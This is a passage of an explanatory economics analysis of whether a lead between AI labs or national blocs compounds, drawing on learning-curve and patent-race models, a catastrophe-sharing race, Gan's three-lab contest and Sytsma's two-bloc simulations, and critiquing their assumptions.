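Because labs own much of what they learn, they also resemble the two firms in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994). The firms sell similar but not identical products to a series of buyers whose preferences they can't fully predict. Each sale gives the winner experience, which lowers its costs until it reaches the bottom of its learning curve. Both firms set their prices with this in mind, so either may accept a low price now to gain experience.

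Cabral and Riordan distinguish two ways a lead can reinforce itself. Under "increasing dominance", the leading firm is more likely than its rival to win the next sale. Under "increasing increasing dominance", its chance of winning also rises as its lead grows. The second is closer to a compounding lead between labs.

Early luck matters much more when the leader's chance of winning the next sale grows with its lead, because a short run of sales can then decide the outcome. Suppose the leader has a 60 percent chance of winning each sale, however far ahead it is. A follower that is one sale behind has a 67 percent chance of ever drawing level, and a follower that is three behind has a 30 percent chance. Now suppose the leader's chance is 60 percent when it is one sale ahead and rises by ten percentage points with each further sale, up to 100 percent. The follower's chance of drawing level falls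 to 51 percent from one sale behind and 4 percent from three behind.

Both kinds of dominance occur if the firms care very little about future profits or care about them almost as much as about present ones. Between these extremes, Cabral and Riordan constructed examples in which a firm needs only two sales to learn everything and neither kind of dominance occurs. A learning curve alone therefore doesn't ensure that the leader pulls away, even when each firm keeps all its own experience.

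They also found that when a longer lead does raise the leader's chance of winning, the firms would be better off if neither could learn, although society as a whole gains from learning. If firms can also avoid fixed costs by leaving the market, the model gives a reason for predatory pricing, which means pricing low to drive out a rival.

A lab's sales bring in money for chips and perhaps useful experience, so a leader might cut prices to take customers from a follower. But selling to other AI developers also gives them better research tools, which can stop the lead from compounding. A low price could weaken a rival that depends on sales while helping one that has its own funding and uses the leader's models for research.

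Firms can forget as well as learn, for example when experienced people leave or old methods stop being useful. Suppose the leader has four units of experience and the follower has one, and each active producer gains one unit a year. The table gives the leader's experience divided by the follower's after five years.

| | Nothing forgotten | 30 percent forgotten each year |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms produce | 1.5 | 1.2 |
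| Only the leader produces | 9 | 20 |

Forgetting makes recent experience more important than old experience. It helps a follower that stays in the market and hurts one that leaves.

An AI lab can store its methods in code and documents, so it may lose less than a factory does when people leave. But AI methods become obsolete quickly, and if a lab stopped training frontier models for two years, little of its experience might still be useful. This would also help a follower that kept training frontier models, because much of the leader's longer experience would be obsolete.

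## Races in which research effort responds to the gap

In the models so far, a lab's progress depends on its software, its chips and what it can copy, and the lab doesn't change its spending when a rival is ahead or behind. Real labs do respond to the gap. A follower may give up or try harder, and a leader may relax. Economists have studied these choices since the 1980s, mostly through patent races, in which the first firm to complete an invention wins a prize and the other gets nothing.

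### When a small lead makes the follower quit

In the simplest model in Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, two firms pay a fixed cost per month to do research. A firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has already spent, and one firm started slightly earlier. The prize is big enough to reward one firm but too small to cover both firms' costs if both stay until the end. However short the head start, the follower quits immediately:

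1. A firm that stays long enough becomes so likely to succeed that it would continue even if its rival never left.
2. The leader reaches that point first. From then on the follower can't drive it out, and would lose money on average by staying.
3. The follower can foresee this, so it doesn't enter the race.

The follower quits even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, because it can never become the favorite. This result also depends on the market being too small for both firms. Several AI developers have stayed near the frontier for years, so either they expect enough revenue to support more than one developer, or their investors will accept losses.

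A follower stays in the race if it has some way to overtake the leader. In the trade models, the follower overtakes because the leader keeps using an old technology, but in a research race it needs luck or secrecy. If research has two stages, a lucky follower may finish the first stage before the leader does, and the former leader may then have to quit.

Fudenberg and colleagues model secrecy by letting each firm take zero, one or two steps per period and see its rival's choice only afterwards. Suppose the prize is worth $100 million, one step costs $5 million, and two steps cost $12 million. The leader has one step left and the follower has two. If the leader takes one step, the follower can tie by taking two, so the leader has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the leader takes two steps 76 percent of the time, and the follower quits 86 percent of the time. A follower that is two steps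 behind always quits, and the leader then takes one step per period.

If firms see each other's progress twice as quickly, half the lead is enough to make the follower quit.

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models a race without luck or secrecy. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Who wins depends not only on each firm's distance from the finish but also on factors such as how much it values the prize and how efficient its research is. A follower with a rich and patient backer could therefore deter the leader.

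### A two-step race

Most firms put in some effort but less than their maximum. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) models a race in which firms can choose any level of effort. Effort is the average number of research steps a firm completes per unit of time, and effort x costs ½x². The first firm to finish all its steps wins a prize, worth 1 here.

A firm's best effort turns out to equal the value it would gain by completing its next step. The two-step race can then be solved backwards:

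1. If both firms have one step left, each position is worth a third of the prize, which is an even chance of winning minus the cost of the effort. Completing the step would add the other two thirds, so each firm's effort is 0.67.
2. If the leader has one step left and the follower two, the follower's next step only brings it level, in a position worth 0.33. It has less to work for, and its effort is 0.25. The leader's is 0.38.
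3. At the start, when both have two steps left, each firm's effort is 0.36.

The table adds Vickers's results for a race of three steps. The last column gives the leader's chance of winning if both firms always made the same effort.

| Steps left (leader, follower) | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning | With equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% | 50% |
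| 2, 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% | 75% |
| 2, 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 77% | 69% |
| 1, 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% | 88% |

If both firms put in equal effort, the expected gap would stay the same until one finished. In this model it widens because the follower has less to gain from its next step and so puts in less effort. A given effort is equally productive at every stage, so better research tools do not contribute to the widening.

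The leader also relaxes when it is far ahead. When it has one step left, its effort is 0.38 if the follower is one step behind it and 0.17 if the follower is two behind. If the follower draws level, both firms increase their effort sharply. Grossman and Shapiro found the same pattern in a two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987). In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers also show that efforts rise as the gap narrows and that the leader works harder than the follower.

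Vickers also solves a tug-of-war, in which the first firm to get a certain number of steps ahead wins the prize. If that number is large, the firms' efforts are as follows.

| Leader's lead | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | How fast the gap widens on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 step | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 steps | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 3 steps | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.03 |

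The leader's effort is twice the follower's when it is one step ahead, four times when it is two ahead and eight times when it is three ahead. But both firms' efforts fall so quickly as the gap widens that it soon almost stops growing. By then the outcome is nearly certain, because a firm two steps ahead has about a 96 percent chance of winning.

### Which firm has more at stake

AI labs keep competing after one of them reaches a milestone. *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) describes two firms that keep competing over time, each earning profits that depend on the gap between them. The gap tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined payoff, which is their profits minus the cost of their efforts.

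To see why combined profits matter, suppose one firm is a step ahead, and the next advance will either put it two steps ahead or bring the follower level.

| Market | Profits if level | Profits if two steps apart | Leader's stake | Follower's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy only the best product | 2 and 2 | 9 and 0 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Customers are loyal | 5 and 5 | 7 and 1 | 7 − 5 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

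In the first market, level firms compete away most of their profits, so the leader would lose more by being caught than the follower would gain by catching up. In the second market, the follower has more at stake. The leader's stake minus the follower's always equals the firms' combined profits when one leads minus their combined profits when they are level.

Vickers reached a similar conclusion for a series of patents. One firm can become increasingly dominant when competition for customers is fierce, but the lead can change hands when competition is milder. If AI labs sell near-identical models at falling prices, their market is closer to the fierce case, which favors the leader.

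Budd and colleagues found equilibria in which effort costs make the laggard work harder than the leader, even though every other effect favors the leader. In these equilibria, the pattern of effort and the movement of the gap reinforce each other, so profits alone don't determine which firm works harder.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found evidence from other industries that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. They argue that competition encourages neck-and-neck firms to innovate, because innovating lets them escape the competition, but discourages laggards. Their model also predicts that more competition widens the average technological gap between leaders and followers.

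### Easier copying also changes the leader's effort

The earlier diffusion equations take the leader's speed as given, but a leader that expects rivals to copy its research has less reason to do that research. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) studies this in a model where a laggard must catch up with the leading technology before it can compete for the lead.

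In the published version, Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2001) found that a little imitation almost always speeds up growth, because firms are level more often, but too much slows it down. The next table illustrates this with invented rates, for a case where a firm can be at most one step ahead and easier copying makes level firms less eager to innovate.

| Copying | Rate at which each level firm innovates (per year) | Rate at which a follower draws level (per year) | Share of time level | Frontier steps per year |
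|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.25 | 20% | 0.20 |
| Some | 0.3 | 0.75 | 56% | 0.33 |
| Very easy | 0.05 | 5.25 | 98% | 0.10 |

Copying keeps the firms closer together in every row. For AI labs, more diffusion would therefore narrow a lead in two ways, by helping the follower and by weakening the leader's incentive to pull ahead. It would not necessarily slow progress at the frontier.

### Labs that share the risk of a disaster

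*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), co-written by one of the economists behind the 1983 patent-race models, considers a race with AI labs in mind. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Development costs nothing, so the risk is the only reason to slow down.

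A firm's profit grows at the rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at the rate β as its rival's does. If the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold, there are three cases:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown at the threshold.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with the threshold.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace is.

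Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profit by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent, and safety advances half as fast as the firms can. Then a joint slowdown is possible only if the risk is at least 5 percent a year, and constant racing is an equilibrium only if the risk is no more than 10 percent a year.

When both firms race, they move at the same top speed, so the gap stays constant. When they pace themselves, the gap closes. The leader slows down or stops to let the follower catch up, because the follower will also slow down once they are level. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader moves at half speed along the threshold while the follower races until the two are level. But if safety is too far behind, waiting would take too long, so the leader keeps racing.

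Secrecy makes it harder for firms to maintain a joint slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's new models stay hidden for a fixed time L until it deploys them. A firm that secretly breaks the slowdown can race for that long before its rival notices, which gives it a lasting lead of L × (1 − g). With L = 6 months and g = 0.5, the lead equals three months of full-speed development.

If the two firms in the example discount future profits at 30 percent a year, a joint slowdown can survive the following delays.

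| Risk of disaster while above the threshold (per year) | Longest delay at which a joint slowdown holds |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10 months |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 10% or more | any delay |

An outside evaluator that tracks internal models, as METR did at Anthropic, would in effect shorten L. In the 1983 model, by contrast, faster monitoring makes a follower quit sooner. Transparency could therefore help two labs slow down together if they fear a disaster, but it could entrench the leader if they compete for a prize that can support only one of them.

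The top speed in this model is always 1, so research productivity doesn't rise with capability and a hidden lead never compounds. The model also assumes that undeployed AI systems produce neither profit nor risk, and it gives them no role in research. If a hidden system sped up work on the next one, the same delay would produce a larger lead and lower the follower's access share.

### A contest among three labs

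In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, research productivity rises tenfold with capability over the takeoff, as in Gan's other models. Three identical labs each choose, once and for all, what share of their compute to devote to capability research. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year multiplies them by 2.5.

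Going slower gives safety research more time, which lowers the total danger, defined as the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole takeoff. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the danger by enough, and Gan calculates the minimum reduction required in three situations.

| Situation | Least reduction in danger that justifies a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff |
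|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race for the prize | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months |
| One rule sets the same share for all labs | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months |

The contest accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083 in the first row. But Gan chose the strength of the contest to make racing labs spend 50 percent, so the model doesn't predict that share. The other two rows also depend on an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25 percent, labs without a contest spend 5.2 percent.

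If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace in the last row.

A single lab's restraint has much less effect. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. They would finish in about 20 months, four years before the lab that slowed down.

### A follower with less to lose

The labs in Gan's model choose their research shares only once, so they can't react as a gap opens. But we can use the same payoffs to see which lab would want to speed up. Suppose there are two labs and, as in Gan's calibration, the prize is worth three times what each lab has even if it loses. The table shows how much a lab's expected payoff would rise if it arrived a month earlier, counting only its better chance of winning the prize.

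| Gap in arrival dates | Leader's gain | Follower's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 year | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 years | 0.3% | 1.1% |

A month gained always raises either lab's chance of winning by the same amount. But the follower has a lower expected payoff, so it would lose less in a catastrophe. It will therefore accept more danger than the leader to go faster.

This is the opposite of the patent races, where the leader works harder because both firms pay the same amount of money for the same effort and the leader has more to gain. In Gan's contest, going faster raises a lab's risk of losing everything, so the leader has more reason to go slowly because it has more to lose.

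A follower may also gamble. Suppose a lab is three steps behind and has time for one more project. A safe project is certain to gain it one step, while a risky one has a 20 percent chance of gaining four. The safe project is better on average, but the lab can win only with the risky one. A leader has no reason to take that bet, so the gamble will usually leave the follower further behind but occasionally put it in front.

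### What chosen effort adds to a compounding lead

The law of motion can include labs' reactions to the gap. Suppose two labs have the same chips and AI does all the research, but each lab decides how much of its compute to use for research. Let m be the effort response, so that a small capability gap x raises the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's research compute to the follower's by m × x.

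1. The leader's better tools and its extra spending together raise the logarithm of its growth rate by λ(1 + m)x compared with the follower's.
2. Harder ideas lower it by βx, as before.
3. The gap therefore changes at the rate

 dx/dt = g × (λ(1 + m) − β) × x.

The lead compounds if r(1 + m) > 1. If the follower can also use the leader's released models, the condition becomes r(1 − s + m) > 1, where s is the access share.

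m is positive if the follower is discouraged, and negative if the leader is complacent or the follower is desperate. Small responses can have a large effect. With λ = 1.2, β = 1 and software that doubles every six months, a small gap grows at 28 percent a year if effort doesn't respond. The gap grows at 69 percent a year if m is 0.25 and shrinks at 14 percent a year if m is −0.25.

Discouragement can make a lead compound even when r is below 1. In the tug-of-war, the leader's effort relative to the follower's doubles with each step. If a step were a doubling of the software level, m would be 1 and the lead would compound for any r above 0.5. If a step were a tenfold improvement, m would be 0.3 and r would have to exceed 0.77. These values come from a race in which the loser gets nothing, so they probably overstate how easily a real lab would become discouraged.

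Research effort also has limits that software doesn't. A lab that already devotes half its compute to research can at most double that share, whether it is trying to extend a lead or catch up. A follower that gives up can cut its share to zero.

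## A two-bloc model with deployment and hardware feedback

A developer with better AI may also win more customers, earn more money and buy more chips, all of which can help its research. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) combines these effects in a model of two competing economies, or blocs, to find out when a temporary lead in AI turns into lasting economic dominance.

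Sytsma calls this a decisive economic advantage. It is a state of competition in which feedback within the economy keeps widening the gap, until nothing the follower could feasibly do would restore the balance in time, short of a large outside shock. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage depends on how far ahead the leader is. Sytsma's economic version depends on which way the gap is moving, so it can begin with a small lead, and it doesn't imply that the leader could coerce anyone. (Sytsma cites Kokotajlo's 2019 argument that gradual progress can produce a decisive lead, but not the 2021 review that withdrew it.)

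The income gap can also grow while the gap in AI capability closes. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the example of DeepSeek, whose R1 model appeared to match the best American models in January 2025. This did not close the gap in computing infrastructure, and it did not necessarily close the gap in how widely each economy uses AI.

### The equations

The model follows four gaps. Each is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, like the capability gap x.

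- The technology gap compares how productive a unit of labor is, whether human or AI.
- The deployment gap compares how much extra labor each bloc gets by putting AI to work.
- The hardware gap compares the capacity to run AI.
- The income gap compares income per person.

With words in place of Sytsma's Greek letters, the equations are:

change in technology gap = head start + technology self-feedback × technology gap + learning × deployment gap

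change in deployment gap = head start + uptake × technology gap + deployment self-feedback × deployment gap − bottleneck × (deployment gap − hardware gap)

change in hardware gap = head start + reinvestment × income gap + hardware self-feedback × hardware gap

The head starts are outside advantages that last between 3 and 24 months and then fade. Self-feedback is negative if a gap tends to close by itself, for example because the follower copies the leader. Technology self-feedback can also be positive, if better technology makes further improvements easier.

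The other coefficients link the gaps. Learning measures how much a bloc gains from using AI at scale, as in older models of learning by doing. Uptake measures how strongly better technology increases the use of AI, and reinvestment measures how strongly higher income speeds up data center construction. The bottleneck term applies only when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap. The leader then wants to run more AI than its hardware allows, and it learns only from what it runs.

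If investment responds quickly, the income gap equals the technology gap plus the deployment gap. If it responds slowly, the income gap starts at 70 percent of that sum and grows as the leader builds up capital.

### How a loop can beat diffusion

In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and the head start has already ended, so only the technology and deployment gaps remain. Suppose that each year, each gap shrinks by 20 percent on its own but also adds 30 percent of its size to the other gap.

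1. Adding the two equations shows that the sum of the gaps changes at −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1 times its size, so it grows by about 10 percent a year.
2. Subtracting them shows that the difference between the gaps changes at −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5 times its size, so it dies away.
3. The two gaps therefore become equal and then grow together at about 10 percent a year.

These two rates, 0.1 and −0.5, are the eigenvalues of the system. Each is the growth rate of one combination of the gaps. If all the eigenvalues are negative, every combination shrinks toward zero and the follower catches up. If one is positive, its combination keeps growing and eventually outweighs the rest, however small the original lead.

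If each gap adds only 10 percent of its size to the other, the rates are −0.1 and −0.3, and the lead disappears. The table compares these cases with one without the loop, where technology still speeds up its own improvement. The leader starts with technology 1.5 times as good as the follower's and no lead in deployment. Each entry is the leader's income divided by the follower's, assuming fast investment.

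| | Start | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak loop (0.1) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.06 |
| Strong loop (0.3) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 19 |
| No loop, technology self-feedback of 0.3 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 3,100 | about 10^70 |

When the coefficients differ, the two eigenvalues still add up to the sum of the two self-feedbacks, and multiplying them gives

technology self-feedback × deployment self-feedback − learning × uptake.

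Both eigenvalues are negative only if their sum is negative and their product is positive. The lead can therefore grow in two ways.

Sytsma introduces an "intelligence explosion", in which technology feeds on itself, as a case where technology self-feedback is positive and large enough to make its sum with deployment self-feedback positive. But deployment self-feedback is always negative in the simulations, so any positive technology self-feedback makes the product of the two negative and the gap grow, as Sytsma points out in a footnote.

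In a "development flywheel", each gap would close on its own, but learning × uptake is larger than the product of the two self-feedbacks. In the example above, that product is 0.04, so it is enough for learning and uptake to each be slightly above 0.2.

### When hardware is scarce

A shortage of hardware weakens the flywheel, because users who can't run the AI don't generate any experience. Technology then depends on the hardware gap instead of the deployment gap, and hardware depends on income. If technology self-feedback is negative and investment is fast, the lead grows when

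learning × reinvestment > technology decay × (hardware decay − reinvestment),

where decay is self-feedback without its minus sign. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat. The leader's income pays for data centers, which let it use more AI and learn more, which raises its income again.

Sytsma's example of a flywheel has self-feedbacks of −0.2, learning and uptake of 0.9, and reinvestment of 0.1. With plentiful hardware, the gaps would grow at 70 percent a year. When hardware is the limit, they still grow, but at 15 percent a year. In another example, which Sytsma calls a stable gap, the gaps would grow at 13 percent a year if hardware were plentiful, but they shrink at about 2 percent a year when it is scarce.

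Slow investment has less effect. When hardware is plentiful, it delays the growth of the income gap but can't turn a growing gap into a shrinking one, because technology and deployment do not depend on capital.

### The 4,000 simulations

Most of the coefficients are unknown, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing values uniformly at random from a range for each.

| Coefficient | Range | Basis |
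|---|---|---|
| Technology self-feedback | −0.30 to 0.50 | how quickly research loses its value, and forecasts of automated AI research |
| Deployment self-feedback | −0.36 to −0.09 | the spread of smartphones |
| Hardware self-feedback | −0.37 to −0.10 | construction times for chip factories and data centers |
| Reinvestment | 0.003 to 0.1 | infrastructure spending of 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP |
| Learning and uptake | 0 to 1 | no precedent, so deliberately wide |

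Each run covered 20 years. Sytsma counted a run as a decisive economic advantage if it had a positive eigenvalue, and separately noted whether the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. These are the results with fast investment:

| Length of head start | Gap closes | Gap widens, but less than hundredfold | Hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
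| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

With slow investment, a longer head start raises the hundredfold share from 38.8 to 58.4 percent but hardly changes how often the gap closes, which stays between 20 and 24 percent of runs.

The middle column contains some mild cases of dominance. On average, the leader in these runs is about 30 percent richer than the follower after 20 years.

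Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had positive technology self-feedback. Another 80 came from the hardware moat. Only two came from the flywheel alone, because a successful flywheel usually runs into a hardware shortage. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with positive technology self-feedback and 14.5 years without it.

### Can the follower stop it?

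Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" is a package of chip controls and supply-chain restrictions that slows both the leader's research and its hardware construction. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to limit the use of the leader's AI in other countries. The table covers only runs that would have reached a hundredfold gap without these measures, and the delays are averages for the runs that still reached it.

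| Policy | Averted, with self-reinforcing technology | Delay (years) | Averted, other runs | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 0.4 | 30.1% | 2.6 |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 0.9 | 67.5% | 4.9 |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 1.3 | 92.8% | 6.9 |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 0.1 | 19.3% | 1.3 |

Sytsma concludes that the right policy depends on why the gap is growing, and that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. When existing technology speeds up further technological progress, strong denial prevents about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if the follower starts early enough.

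The 92.8 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the definition of a decisive economic advantage, which requires that no feasible policy can restore the balance in time. These runs count as decisive advantages in the simulations even though a policy keeps nearly all of them below a hundredfold gap. A positive eigenvalue is a much weaker condition, since it shows only that a gap will grow if nothing changes.

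### Results that follow from the chosen ranges

Technology self-feedback is uniformly distributed between −0.30 and 0.50, so it is positive in 62.5 percent of draws. With the other ranges in the table, a positive value always makes the gap grow, regardless of hardware supply or investment speed, so the chosen ranges guarantee that more than three fifths of the runs diverge.

The share of runs that converge also follows from the coefficient ranges. Applying the condition for scarce hardware to every possible combination of coefficients, without simulation, gives a share of 20 percent. (If hardware were always plentiful, it would be 5 percent.) If technology self-feedback could only be negative, the share would be 53 percent.

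The length of the head start hardly affects whether the gap closes, because the eigenvalues of these linear equations depend on the coefficients, not on the size of the gap. A longer head start can turn a closing gap into a growing one only if it changes whether hardware is scarce.

The 96 percent figure also depends on the ranges. About 78 percent of the runs with positive technology self-feedback reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. If the chance of positive self-feedback were 10 percent instead of 62.5 percent, and nothing else changed, the share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap would fall from 51 to 13 percent. The share of those runs with positive self-feedback would fall from 96 to 61 percent.

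Technology self-feedback can also be present without being the main cause of the growth in the gaps. Suppose learning and uptake are each 0.5, deployment self-feedback is −0.2 and technology self-feedback is only 0.01. With plentiful hardware, the gaps grow at 42 percent a year, compared with 41 percent without any technology self-feedback. Sytsma's method still counts the run with technology self-feedback as an intelligence explosion.

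### The upper bound of 0.5

Sytsma derives the highest value of technology self-feedback from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research would speed up software progress:

1. Software doubles about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year.
2. If automation makes progress four times as fast and only the leader has it, the leader gains an extra 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year.
3. Half of software progress counts toward the technology gap, and a quarter of the advantage survives copying by the follower. Sytsma assumes both fractions.
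4. The result is 4.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

This is a difference between two growth rates, so it widens the technology gap by about 0.5 every year, whatever the gap's current size. It therefore belongs in the equation as a head start, but Sytsma uses it as the self-feedback coefficient, which multiplies the gap. Both numbers are rates per year, but they have the same effect only when the gap is exactly 1, which makes the leader's technology about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

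A self-feedback coefficient of 0.5 understates how fast the leader pulls away when the gap is small and enormously overstates it when the gap is large. Suppose the leader's technology starts 1.5 times as good and deployment plays no part. If the gap widens by 0.53 a year, the ratio is 2.5 after one year, 21 after five and about 280 after ten. With a self-feedback coefficient of 0.5, the ratios over the same periods are 1.9, 130 and about 6 × 10^25.

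The law of motion from the earlier sections gives a better way to choose this coefficient. While the gap between two equally equipped developers is small, it grows at the rate p × g − δ, where p is the acceleration exponent, g is the leader's growth rate and δ is the diffusion rate. This rate does multiply the gap. The table uses p = 0.3 and compares zero diffusion with Gan's diffusion rate of 10.6 percent a month.

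| Software doubling time | No diffusion | Gan's diffusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.42 | −0.85 |
| 6 weeks | 1.7 | 0.39 |

A value of 0.5 is therefore reasonable for some cases, even though its derivation is wrong. But Sytsma's range is too narrow at both ends. The strongest diffusion in the simulations halves the technology gap in 2.3 years, while diffusion at Gan's rate would halve it in 6.5 months. The coefficient would also change as research sped up, but Sytsma keeps it constant for 20 years.

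### If catching up gets easier with distance

The gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so if the gap grows exponentially, the ratio soon becomes absurdly large. With a self-feedback of 0.5, the leader in the last example would be ahead by a factor with more than 3,800 digits after 20 years.

Sytsma mentions a remedy in a footnote, which is to let the follower catch up more easily when it is further behind. Fewer gaps then grow, and those that do eventually stop growing at some large but finite size. For example, if technology self-feedback is 0.1 when the gap is tiny and falls by 0.05 per unit of gap, the gap settles at 2, which means the leader is 7.4 times as good. If self-feedback falls by only 0.02 per unit, the gap settles at 5 and the leader is about 150 times as good.

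Sytsma's test would classify both leads as growing without limit, because the self-feedback is positive at the start. Whether either lead ever reaches a hundredfold depends on how quickly catching up gets easier as the gap grows, which the simulations leave out. Catching up could also get harder with distance, as Benhabib and Spiegel found for countries, and a large gap would then widen even faster.

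### How much the policies change

The strong version of denial lowers technology self-feedback by 0.06. The coefficient can be as high as 0.5, so the reduction makes it negative in only 12 percent of the cases where it was positive. Denial may look weak against self-reinforcing technology mainly because Sytsma's package lowers self-feedback so little. Sytsma gives no evidence of how large a reduction real policies could achieve.

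The benefit of acting early is partly a result of the simulation's 20-year limit. In these equations, a policy changes the growth rates by the same amount however large the gap is. With technology self-feedback at 0.25 and no role for deployment, the gap takes 4.2 years to grow from fivefold to a hundredfold. Strong denial that begins at fivefold extends this by 1.3 years, to 5.5 years. If the follower acts at twofold instead, the delay is 2.4 years. A longer delay makes it more likely that the simulation will end before the gap reaches a hundredfold, but the gap is still growing at that point.

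### From blocs to labs

The conditions for a growing gap apply to any two competitors whose gaps follow these equations, but the coefficients would differ for labs. Knowledge probably spreads faster between rival labs than between rival blocs, which would lower technology self-feedback.

This could change once AI does the research. A commenter on Forethought's post about countries expected leaks and spying to fall sharply, because no human would have the important knowledge any more and AI systems would be easier to keep from leaking than a whole industry of people.

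Feedback between labs can also speed up all of them without widening the leader's lead. In a version of Burtsev's model with several labs, an improvement at one lab helps the others improve too. Suppose that each improvement leads to 0.7 further improvements at the same lab and 0.4 at its only rival. Neither lab could sustain acceleration alone, but together they can, because each improvement leads to 1.1 more across the two labs. But the difference between the labs shrinks, since only 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 of it carries over to the next round. It would shrink even if each improvement led to 1.2 more at the same lab, as long as it still led to 0.4 at the rival. Sytsma's equations contain only the gaps, so they can't show whether the blocs are speeding up together.

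Foreign deployment is less of a problem for a lab than for a country, because a lab can sell its models all over the world and learn from how customers use them. Forethought argues that a leading country would struggle to keep the benefits of its AI at home, because most factories and workers are elsewhere. American AI might, for example, direct German workers in German factories, and the new machines would be in Germany. Trade also allows the rest of the world to grow as a single economy, which a leader could outgrow only if it began with more than half of world output. Sytsma's model leaves out this kind of trade.

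The hardware moat is less certain between labs than between blocs, because a follower with outside funding can keep buying chips even if it earns little. But the feedback loop could also be stronger if investors prefer the leader, which could then buy chips long before it earned the money to pay for them. Forethought suggests that more impressive demonstrations might attract this investment and help one company buy most of the world's AI chips.

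A follower lab also can't use most of the defenses that the follower bloc uses in Sytsma's model. Only a government can impose export controls and procurement rules, and it may have no reason to help one domestic lab against another.

Forethought considers it unlikely, though surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would need a monopoly on frontier AI and then have to turn it into physical capital before a rival caught up. If it bought $1 trillion of equipment and had nine months left, the equipment would have to double every month to exceed the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AI can do all human work. At that rate, the company would have less than $2 trillion when its monopoly ended. Forethought later added that a software intelligence explosion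 might give a company much better AI than this by the time it began expanding, which would make fast enough growth more plausible.

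## Takeoff simulations with a leading and a trailing developer

Sytsma's equations track the gap between two blocs but not how capable either one is. Takeoff simulations calculate a developer's capability month by month, usually starting around the time AI takes over AI research. Each step calculates the research labor the current AI supplies, combines it with the compute available for experiments, and raises the software level accordingly. Nobody knows the true inputs, so researchers run the calculation many times with different values.

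Most of these simulations model a single developer, because they are built to forecast when AI will reach some milestone, and only the leader matters for that. Adding a second developer would also require a forecast of its compute and a rule for what it learns from the first, and both are hard to estimate.

### A single lab after full automation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, models software progress from the day a lab deploys AI that can do all its research. They assume the lab replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable but think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. Compute stays fixed from then on, and software follows the law of motion, with labor and compute combined in a Cobb-Douglas function.

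| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns parameter, r, with compute fixed | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the software ceiling, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
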